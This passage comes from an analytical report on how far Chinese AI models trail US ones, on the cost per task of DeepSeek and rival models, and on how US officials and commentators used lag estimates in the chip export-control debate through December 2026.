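On the longer task, V4 Pro at its April list price costs 27% less than GPT-5.4 mini and 88% less than a model with Opus 5's prices. The 27% figure is more useful to someone choosing between cheap models, and the 88% figure to someone who uses a frontier model for everything and wonders whether they need to.

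CAISI's selection rule makes a close result likely because it excludes US models with much more expensive tokens, even those that need very few tokens. Finding such models is a major reason to measure end-to-end cost. If CAISI had applied the rule using DeepSeek's discounted prices, GPT-5.4 mini might not have qualified either, leaving no US model to compare, because its output price was five times V4 Pro's.

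The change in the US reference model also explains much of the swing towards DeepSeek between 2025 and 2026. Future AGI's *DeepSeek R1 vs GPT-5 mini* lists GPT-5 mini at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens. GPT-5.4 mini cost three times as much for input and 2.25 times as much for output. If OpenAI had kept the old prices, V4 Pro would have been the more expensive model on all seven benchmarks. Even on its best one, where it cost 47% as much as GPT-5.4 mini, it would have been at least 6% dearer. (This assumes that the price of cached input would have been lower in the same proportion.)

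OpenAI's customers got a better model for the higher price. GPT-5.4 mini solved 73% of SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's tests, ten percentage points more than the full-sized GPT-5 had in 2025. But the swing in relative cost reflects OpenAI's pricing of small models as much as DeepSeek's efficiency.

### What others have measured

Artificial Analysis found a far larger cost advantage for V4 Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, in August 2026. It estimated that V4 Flash cost an average of 3 cents per test, compared with 86 cents for Kimi K3, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models*. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* gives 3 cents as the cost of the entire benchmark suite, which must be a mistake because the suite cost thousands of dollars with each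 of the other three models.

These figures reflect both token prices and the number of tokens used, and they include the cost of tests that a model fails. But the models are not equally capable, so the figure for V4 Flash is the cost of running it, not the cost of matching Fable 5's results.

The 3-cent figure also predates the August price rise. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reports an increase from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens at peak times. The $0.28 matches V4 Flash's output price. V4 Flash's price for cached input rose fivefold at peak. The same tests would therefore cost up to about 15 cents at peak, provided the price of uncached input rose no more than fivefold. V4 Flash would still have cost less than a tenth as much as Sol.

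American models can be cheap to run too. Taboga's table lists Artificial Analysis's costs for running its full index on six models, and xAI's Grok 4.5 was the cheapest at $640. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $712, even though its price per token was lower than Grok's.

Evidence from companies that use the models is consistent with the Artificial Analysis results. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, which tracks how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of US models. The figure isn't specific to DeepSeek, and "reasonably well" is not a test score.

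In the same article, Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, says Chinese developers found much cheaper ways to compute attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others. That would lower the cost of processing each token, but Kimi K3 uses twice as many tokens as the typical model, which raises the cost of a task again.

### V4.1 Flash against cheap US models

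By September 2026, DeepSeek had more competition at the bottom of the market. These are the prices per million tokens that Franzen gives:

| Model | Developer | Uncached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3, "Contributor" | Meta | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| **V4.1 Flash, off-peak** | DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| **V4.1 Flash, peak** | DeepSeek | $0.30 | $1.20 |
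| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | Google | $0.75 | $3.75 |

Luna is there because OpenAI cut its price by 80% at the end of July, three weeks after launch, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). So the launch prices must have been about $1 and $6.

If Luna's cached input costs a tenth as much as its uncached input, as with Sol and GPT-5.4 mini, Luna would cost about 4.2 cents on the shorter example task and 6.6 cents on the longer one. V4.1 Flash costs about the same as Luna on the shorter task at peak times. Off-peak, it costs half as much as Luna on the shorter task and a little over a third as much on the longer one.

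Franzen gives an example in which DeepSeek's advantage is much bigger. If an agent rereads the same 500,000 tokens 100 times, the cached tokens would cost $0.15 with V4.1 Flash off-peak, $20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 with Opus 5. But this leaves out new input and output, which make up most of V4.1 Flash's bill even on the longer example task. The total cost of that task is about 64 times as high with Opus 5 as with V4.1 Flash, compared with 167 times in Franzen's example.

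We can't tell from these prices alone which model is the best value, because Luna, Muse Spark and V4.1 Flash may differ in ability and in how many tokens they use to complete the same task. A CAISI-style comparison of the cost of completed tasks would help, but CAISI did not include costs in its July report on GLM-5.2.

### How long until DeepSeek offers the same for less?

One way to include cost in the lag is to count the months between the first US model to reach a level of ability and the first DeepSeek model to offer that level at a lower price. This lag can't be shorter than the ordinary one, because DeepSeek has to reach the level before it can sell it. The two are equal if the first DeepSeek model to reach the level is also cheaper than the US model.

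In January 2025, R1 reached the level of o1-preview, just over four months after that model's release. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60, according to Taboga. In coding, V4 Flash took about two months to catch up. Axios puts the finished version, released at the end of July 2026, close to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on tests of complex coding, at 28 cents per million output tokens against $25. CAISI matched V4 Pro's overall level to that of GPT-5, a lag of eight and a half months that no price cut could have shortened.

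DeepSeek looks closer when its lag is measured from when a low-priced model first reached the same level of ability. OpenAI got there first in both of CAISI's comparisons, but only by weeks, while V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier. GPT-5 mini came out two weeks before V3.1 and cost less to use. GPT-5.4 mini came out in March 2026, at least three weeks before V4 Pro, and performed similarly, although V4 Pro was cheaper on five of CAISI's seven benchmarks even at list prices. DeepSeek's price cut in May then made V4 Pro cheaper on all seven.

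### Are DeepSeek's prices below cost?

A company can sell below cost to win customers, so its prices may show how much money it is willing to lose rather than how efficient its models are. DeepSeek's prices have moved too much to track its costs closely. The price of V4 Pro's output fell by 75% within weeks of launch, then rose in August to 4.5 times the discounted level at peak times. According to Liu, DeepSeek said that charging more at busy times would help it allocate resources sensibly. That suggests a shortage of computing capacity, which could push prices up even if earlier prices covered the cost of running the model.

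OpenAI's prices don't track its costs either. Luna is unlikely to have become 80% cheaper to run within three weeks, so OpenAI probably either had a large margin at launch or accepted a small margin or a loss after the price cut.

Because V4 Pro's weights are open, other companies can partly check whether DeepSeek's price covers the cost of serving the model. They can download it and sell access to it, paying for chips but not for training. If they can charge less than DeepSeek and still make money, DeepSeek's price covers that cost. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), which tracks 19 hosts of the April version, listed the Chinese company Baidu at $0.171 for input and $0.341 for output in October, both about 60% below DeepSeek's discounted prices. Baidu may be losing money on the service too, but its prices make it less likely that DeepSeek's low prices in May depended on a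 large subsidy.

Headline prices can also be misleading. The same page advertises a best price of $0.169 for input and $0.341 for output "via Relace", but Relace charges $4.20 for output, and the $0.341 is Baidu's price. Relace also charges $0.13 for cached input, about nine times as much as Baidu. Running the longer example task on the same model would cost about 30 cents with Relace and 4 cents with Baidu. At Relace's prices, V4 Pro is more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, even though Relace has the lowest input price on the list.

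For V4.1 Flash, the cheapest host depends on the task. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists 31 hosts, some with much lower input prices than DeepSeek but higher cached prices. The three hosts with the lowest input prices charge between $0.01 and $0.015 per million cached tokens, while DeepSeek charges $0.003 off-peak. This makes DeepSeek's own service slightly cheaper than all three on the longer task.

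Prices can also change from day to day. On OpenRouter, which forwards requests to hosts, the output price of V4.1 Flash changed six times between 17 and 26 November, moving between about 11 and 60 cents, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026). Readers can therefore check a cost comparison only if it gives the date, the host and a breakdown of tokens.

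### Tasks a cheaper model can't do

A discount is worth most when the cheap model can do most of the work. Suppose a customer tries the cheap model first and pays for an expensive one only when the cheap one fails. The average cost per task is

c + (1 − p) × C,

where c and C are the costs of the cheap and the expensive model and p is the share of tasks that the cheap model completes. With Kanitkar's figures (c is a fifth of C, and p is 75%), the average is 45% of the cost of using the expensive model for everything. The saving is smaller in practice, because someone has to check the cheap model's work, and a mistake that nobody notices may cost more than the tokens.

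A cheaper model can also be run more times for the same money. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one success. If each attempt costs a fiftieth as much as one with the expensive model, all 22 together cost less than half as much as a single attempt with the expensive model. But this only works if there is an automatic way to recognise the successful attempt, such as running a program's tests.

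A lower price per token doesn't help if the model's chance of success is close to zero, as Kimi K3's was on ExploitBench when it had to complete an attack.

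## How did each side of the export-control debate use the figures?

Supporters and critics of the chip controls have both used short and long lags to support their arguments. Critics took a short lag as proof that the controls were futile, while supporters took it as a reason to tighten them before China caught up. A long lag could be used to argue that the controls were working, or that the United States was far enough ahead to sell China more chips. Officials often gave a figure for the lag in speeches and interviews, but their published reasons for changing the rules mostly concerned smuggling, supply and trade.

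### Did R1 prove that the controls had failed?

The controls were more than two years old when DeepSeek released R1, and some observers had expected Chinese companies to be far behind by then. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, reported that commentators and policymakers were asking whether the controls had failed and whether large-scale computing still mattered.

Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, replied at the end of January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He called V3 close to US models that were 7 to 10 months older. The figure seems to compare training dates, since Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before it. The two models were released only six months apart.

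Amodei accepted that DeepSeek had come close to the frontier for less money, and argued that this made the controls more important. He did not use the lag as evidence that they were working. He reasoned that companies spend the savings from cheaper training on better models, so DeepSeek's methods would soon be used in models that cost billions of dollars. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. Several US companies would have that many. If the United States did not enforce its controls well, Chinese companies might too, and China could turn AI into a military advantage.

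As for the charge of failure, Amodei answered that nobody had designed the controls to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the major US companies had no more than two or three times as many. Traders can hide $1 billion of business, but hardly $100 billion. The reported stock was a mix of three chips. Any H100s must have been smuggled, while the H800s had probably reached China before the October 2023 ban. The third chip, the H20, was weaker for training and still legal, and Amodei wanted it banned. (Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.)

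Amodei also thought V3's low cost was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling by a factor of about four a year, so a model roughly a year newer than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet should cost a quarter to a third as much to train. V3 was also weaker than those models, which he counted as a further twofold reduction in cost. It would therefore have been on trend for V3 to cost about an eighth as much to train as the older models.

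Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), by John Villasenor, came to the opposite conclusion the same week. Villasenor argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because they forced DeepSeek's engineers to use chips efficiently, which engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to do. Once China made leading chips of its own, it would have efficient methods as well. He also pointed out two older weaknesses of the controls. There was a large black market for chips, and companies could easily use chips in another country without owning them. He thought the United States should stay ahead of China through investment and friendlier regulation at home.

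Villasenor based his argument on V3's reported cost rather than on how far DeepSeek lagged, and the argument depended on that cost being accurate. He and Amodei disagreed mainly about why DeepSeek was efficient. Villasenor credited the scarcity of chips, while Amodei thought DeepSeek simply had very good engineers and had not been much shorter of chips than US companies.

Some of DeepSeek's own statements helped supporters of controls. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that the company needed four times the computing power to get comparable results. He also said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

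Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, who quoted Liang in the newsletter ChinaTalk, thought it was too early to call the controls ineffective. They argued that serious restrictions began only in October 2023, because the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. Chinese companies were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips bought before the ban, while US companies were building centres with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang thought the controls' effect would become clear when Chinese companies needed to replace or expand their centres. They expected the controls to limit the number of users a Chinese company could serve more than its ability to train one good model, since AI companies typically use 60–80% of their computing power to run models.

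Others blamed how the government had written the rules. According to a February 2025 commentary in The Wire China, the Commerce Department realised its mistake about the H800 within a month of the October 2022 controls but did not ban the chip until October 2023. If it had banned the H800 sooner, DeepSeek might have had to train V3 on H20s, which have about 15% of the H100's computing performance.

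The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) called the claim that export controls are futile "shortsighted". Mark Kennedy, a former member of Congress, told AFP that DeepSeek's success did not undermine the controls' future effectiveness, and suggested that Washington could expand them.

In testimony to the House Science Committee in 2025, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS separated two claims that commentators often conflated. He saw some merit in parts of the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency showed the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI. He rejected the claim that nobody needs huge numbers of advanced chips to build and run strong models, pointing out that the $5.6 million figure for V3 left out the cost of the hundreds of experiments that led to the final run.

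### David Sacks's three to six months

David Sacks, then the White House AI and cryptocurrency "czar", estimated a shorter lag than Amodei did. On 28 January 2025 he put the US lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He reasoned that R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, which he said had come out about four months earlier. The model released then was o1-preview, not the full o1.

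Sacks said that having a lot of chips was still a great advantage, so the United States should build more data centres. He did not conclude that the export controls had failed. He also wanted US companies to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models, which he thought would slow down the "copycat" models. He blamed the small US lead partly on complacency and on time US companies had spent on diversity programmes.

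In June he gave the same range at a conference in Washington and called AI "a very close race" (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). This time he used the range to warn that too much regulation could hold American companies back.

Sacks also defended the Trump administration's decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. "Diffusion of our technology should be a good word," he said, as quoted by Muhammad Zuhair of the technology site Wccftech. He feared that Chinese chips would take any market the Americans left, much as Huawei had sold telecoms equipment to Gulf states. He therefore used the short lag to argue for selling more American chips to third countries, though not to China.

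TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* reports that the White House later clarified that Sacks had meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Both gaps help his argument, because the small gap in models makes the race urgent and the larger gap in chips gives other countries a reason to buy American chips.

Sacks's estimate stayed at three to six months between January and June, while DeepSeek's lag on Epoch AI's index grew from six weeks to about six months. His estimate was a fair summary of the measurements available in June, which ranged from under three months to about seven. But it was a rough impression that he repeated, and it would not have shown whether the gap was growing.

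### Jensen Huang's nanoseconds

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, gave the shortest estimate of the lag. Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China, and Huang argued that restricting exports could backfire on the United States.

In spring 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told reporters that China was "not behind" in AI, or perhaps "right behind", according to Cove's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is 'right behind' in AI*. That autumn, on the BG2 podcast, he mocked the idea that China was two or three years behind. "They're nanoseconds behind us," he said, adding that America had to compete.

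News reports differed on what Nvidia's Jensen Huang meant when he called China "nanoseconds behind" the US. Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* applied the remark to AI. midian182's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls China "nanoseconds behind" the US in chips* applied it to chips and also reported his plea to let American companies compete in China. Paul's *‘Nanoseconds behind’* (2025) noted that Nvidia was trying to resume H20 shipments to Chinese customers at the time.

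In November, just after the administration refused to let Nvidia sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, Huang said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" (Combs, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*). According to Fortune (2025), the statement softened his earlier prediction that China would win the AI race.

The measurements from that week don't support him. Kimi K2 Thinking, China's best model by CAISI's tests, was six and a half months behind on Epoch's scores.

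In December Huang said that Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in AI chips, though he warned against assuming that China can't manufacture. So he too saw a small gap in models and a large one in chips. Amodei had seen similar gaps in January but reached the opposite conclusion about policy. He reasoned that if Huawei's chips were much worse than Nvidia's and China couldn't make enough of them, the United States could still deny China the millions of chips it would need.

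### Lutnick's "trailing far behind"

When CAISI published its evaluation of V3.1 on 30 September 2025, NIST quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that it showed "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His statement did not mention chips. He urged customers to buy American, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI was more careful. In disclaimers quoted by MeriTalk, which covers government technology, it said that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and that the measurements had known methodological limitations.

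CAISI did not give the lag in months that September, so "far behind" was Lutnick's own reading of the score gaps. On Epoch's scores, V3.1 was probably five to nine months behind. Less than four months earlier, Sacks had called a lag of three to six months "a very close race". The two senior officials in the same administration described fairly similar lags in nearly opposite words, Sacks to argue against domestic regulation and Lutnick to warn against Chinese models.

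### Did officials cite the lag when they changed the chip rules?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, loosened and tightened the rules in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025, it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rules by the law firm Morrison Foerster, links that decision to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Sacks made his "very close race" remark in June 2025, a month after the announcement.

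The government also began to require a licence for the H20 in 2025. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites the multibillion-dollar charge Nvidia took on its unsold stock. Amodei had asked for a ban on the H20 in January, and Heim and Huang had also urged the government to deal with the chip. They based their arguments on the chip's capabilities. It was weak for training but good at running models, which matters more for reasoning models because they write so much text for each answer.

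The biggest loosening came in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau judges applications to sell certain chips to China, which opened the way for Nvidia's H200, a stronger relative of the H100. The rule attached conditions, set out in the version posted by the Federal Register:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from US customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for them.
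- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that prohibited users can't reach the chips remotely.

None of these conditions depends on how far Chinese models lag behind US ones. The cap depends only on US demand. If US customers bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000, ten times the number of chips DeepSeek reportedly had when Amodei wrote.

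On 21 January, six days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register, President Trump was asked about the AI race at the World Economic Forum and said, "We're leading China by a lot." Experts told PolitiFact, which checked the claim, that China was only months behind. The timing suggests the argument that a big lead makes chip sales safe, but Trump did not mention chip sales in this remark. That argument is harder to find in officials' own words than the other three. The White House came close when it said Chinese chips were one to two years behind, but it was clarifying Sacks's estimate, not giving a reason to sell to China.

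In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) tightened, or at least restated, its reading of the rules. Exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, even if the company's data centre was elsewhere. This requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so BIS's decision not to enforce that rule had not removed it.

### The eight-month cushion

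In the spring of 2026, those who argued that the controls were working relied on a moderately long lag. Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April that China's top models trailed American ones "by several months or more". He said that export controls and a lack of capital had together limited Chinese laboratories' access to computing. To illustrate the lack of capital, he noted that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alibaba's planned annual spending was less than a quarter of Microsoft's. Chan did not estimate how much of the lag came from each cause.

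Two weeks after the hearing, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind US frontier models. In July, Axios wrote in *China just erased America's AI lead* that US AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag, and it used CAISI's estimate as its main example.

Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, warned in May that Chinese models could have advanced hacking abilities within six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. Speaking ahead of Trump's trip to meet Xi Jinping, he thought the two countries might find some common ground on AI. A short lag can therefore be used to argue for negotiation as well as competition.

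### July 2026: had Kimi K3 erased the lead?

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Axios declared that America's commanding lead was gone and suggested that the eight-month lead might have disappeared. It cited Arena, where users preferred Kimi K3 to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for building websites and other user interfaces. Kimi K3 also placed above Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking and cost 40% less.

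That comparison involved different companies' models and different tests. CAISI's eight-month figure was a DeepSeek model's lag on tests that included hacking and large software jobs, while the new evidence was a Moonshot model's ranking in user votes. CAISI's next figure, published the day after Kimi K3's release, was a six-month lag for GLM-5.2.

The idea that the US lead had vanished spread anyway. In the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Some experts had put it at three years or more in late 2022. (Alibaba, which makes some of the models in question, owns the newspaper.) Chow described three questions facing Washington, none of them about selling chips to China: how tightly to control access to frontier US models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight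 models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI.

People who accepted that the lag was short blamed it on different things. Sacks said Kimi K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*). In the same article, the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wanted Congress to investigate and questioned a trillion dollars of American spending on AI infrastructure.

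Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science and technology office, blamed evasion of the controls. In a post on 22 July, he accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that the United States bars Nvidia from selling to Chinese companies, and of using more GB300s in Thailand. He also said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports the accusations and adds that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

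If Kratsios was right, a critic could still say that the controls had failed to keep the chips from Moonshot. A supporter could answer that Moonshot had needed banned chips to get so close, which is a reason to enforce the ban. Amodei had made a similar point about DeepSeek's reported H100s.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions if the administration found that Chinese models had stolen from American companies. He said there were "watermarks" of US models inside Chinese ones. Parts of the administration also wanted to restrict Chinese open models in the United States. Many companies had reason to object because they preferred the Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones, as CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported.

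In 2025 Huang had cited China's closeness to the US in AI to argue for selling chips there, but by 2026 he was using it to argue against banning Chinese models in the US. He still thought the models were good, but no longer presented them as a threat. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he called them "excellent" and said there was "zero possibility" of China running US companies off the road. He said American companies should be free to use the models, and the government should punish misconduct such as breach of contract instead of banning them. He added that cheap open models would increase demand for chips, which is good for Nvidia.

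CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, gave the most direct reply to the claim that the US lead was gone. A week after Kimi K3's release, it and UK AISI published joint hacking tests in which the top US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, more than twice Kimi K3's score. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, presented the result as a reason to question Washington's anxiety.

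That reply covers only hacking, while Arena's users had been comparing answers and web pages, so both findings can be correct. The government test is more relevant to concerns about cyberattacks, and Arena to concerns about American companies losing customers. Neither result measures how much chips contributed to the gap.

### What Chinese state media made of the figures

Chinese state media mostly cited figures that showed a short lag, and treated American restrictions as a sign of weakness. In the Global Times article *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Zhang Yiyi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who said the proposed bans showed fear of losing a technological monopoly and predicted that such restrictions would not stop China's progress.

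In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) led with Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% and also cited the Stanford AI Index's 2.7%. Its estimate of the lag in months came from Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and that the gap had since narrowed to two or three months.

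The first part of that claim exaggerates how much DeepSeek changed. The longest Chinese lag in Epoch's data since 2023 was 14 months, and it ended before V3 and R1 came out. The lag given in the second part is close to the recent figures for Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, but shorter than most other estimates. It also leaves out the second half of 2025, when leading Chinese models were six months or more behind on Epoch's scores for much of the time.

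The same article included points that supporters of the controls could have used. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, saw weaknesses in harder reasoning and tool use. He said Chinese AI chips often run on different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said China still had to catch up in high-end chips.

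Bloomberg's Robert Lea concluded from his 3% figure that the speed of the catch-up raised doubts about how long the American lead would last and could help Chinese companies win a larger share of the world market. China Daily supported this view with usage figures from OpenRouter, where V4.1 Flash was the most-used model, with about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days. Those figures show that customers like the model at its price, but not how capable it is compared with Opus 5 or Fable 5.

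Jin and colleagues make an academic version of the argument that export controls backfire. They counted forks, copies of a software project that people make to work on it, around major US policy events. Weekly forks of Chinese projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American ones, and the difference was largest around export controls. They cited Stanford's figure of a 1.7% gap between open and closed models on some benchmarks to show how good open models had become. They present the pattern in forks as an association, and it concerns how Chinese developers work more than how far their best models lag.

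### The rules in December 2026

The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main target is remote access, one of the two weaknesses that Villasenor had named 22 months earlier and the one that Kratsios accused Moonshot of exploiting in Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster's guide and the reports on H200 and Blackwell sales, the main rules are now:

| Transaction | Rule |
|---|---|
| Selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies | Barred |
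| Selling H200s to China | Needs a licence, subject to the January conditions |
| Supplying a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies "significant" computing power | Needs a licence |
| Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Needs a licence, with an exception for US-headquartered users |

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on how many calculations a chip can do per second. An H100 counts for about 15,800, so roughly 760 reach the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would be far above the limit. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid it by spreading the chips over several sites. It also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had left unenforced since May 2025.

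The government again cited evasion as its reason. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that companies could otherwise use data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. BIS called the United States the global leader in AI but gave no estimate of the lag and cited no evaluation. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the text of the rule, which states that the aim is to make it harder for companies from China and other "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Lutnick chose the five extra countries because he saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there would end up elsewhere.

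The rule's timing also had little to do with any benchmark. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia days earlier. Johnson writes that the scandal included reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of those chips may have gone to China.

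While the Commerce Department was tightening the rules on remote access, it was also hurrying sales of a strong chip, Nvidia's H200, to China itself. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Companies can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February to get a licence.

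## What can the lag show about whether chip controls work?

Judging the chip controls by the lag requires knowing how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls, which nobody can observe. The usual argument is that a long lag means the controls work and a short one means they have failed. It assumes that the controls leave Chinese companies with less computing power (compute), that less compute makes their models worse, and that the lag reflects the damage. Each of these steps is partly true.

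### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls on the lag is

effect = observed lag − lag without the controls.

Evaluators can estimate the observed lag, but they can't observe the counterfactual lag, meaning how far behind Chinese companies would be if they could have bought any chip they liked after October 2022.

Suppose Chinese models stay seven months behind, year after year. These three hypothetical cases all fit:

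| Case | Observed lag | Lag without controls | Effect of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effect | 7 months | 1 month | +6 months |
| Weak effect | 7 months | 6 months | +1 month |
| Backfire | 7 months | 9 months | −2 months |

In the strong case, Chinese companies had the money and engineers to nearly catch up, and only the shortage of chips stopped them. In the weak case, they would have trailed anyway because US companies had more money. In the backfire case, the shortage pushed their engineers to find efficient methods they would otherwise have missed. A change in the lag doesn't show whether the controls work either. The lag could fall from ten months to five even if the controls work well, as long as it would have fallen to zero without them.

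Comparing the lag before and after the chip controls would help show whether they work, but Epoch AI's record of the Chinese lag starts in 2023, when the first controls were already in force. The claims that China was two or three years behind in 2022 are based on recollection rather than scores on a common test.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), raises the same problem for a different policy. They want to know what the gap would be if US companies slowed down, which today's lag doesn't show. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States (including smuggled chips, distillation and espionage). A US slowdown and a chip ban would each affect the two parts differently.

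### Do the controls reduce Chinese compute?

Chinese laboratories have less compute than US ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Osmonbekov cites a White House report that puts the US share of the world's compute at 74%.

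Money accounts for some of that gap, though, so not all of it is the effect of the controls. A company that can't afford ten times as many chips wouldn't have them under any export rule. Separating the two causes would require estimating how many chips Chinese companies would have bought at ordinary prices.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, 14 months before V3 came out. The short lags of V3 and R1 therefore show little about the stricter rules that followed. Companies use chips for years, and a large training run can take months, so a rule may take a long time to affect released models.

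The US government has meanwhile kept changing its chip controls. It restricted the H20 in 2025, opened a route for exports of the stronger H200 in January 2026 and tightened the rules on remote access that November. Also in November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro measured about two months behind on the Progress Index. A critic could call the controls useless, a supporter could blame smuggled chips, and someone else could credit the January loosening, because the two-month figure is compatible with all three explanations.

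### Does less compute mean worse models?

On average, companies with fewer chips build weaker models, and model size is only part of the reason. Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. A company with fewer chips can test fewer ideas, so it also discovers better methods more slowly.

For individual models, the link is loose. These are Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, in units of 10^24 arithmetic operations, next to its capability scores:

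| Model | Release | Training compute | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 138.5 |

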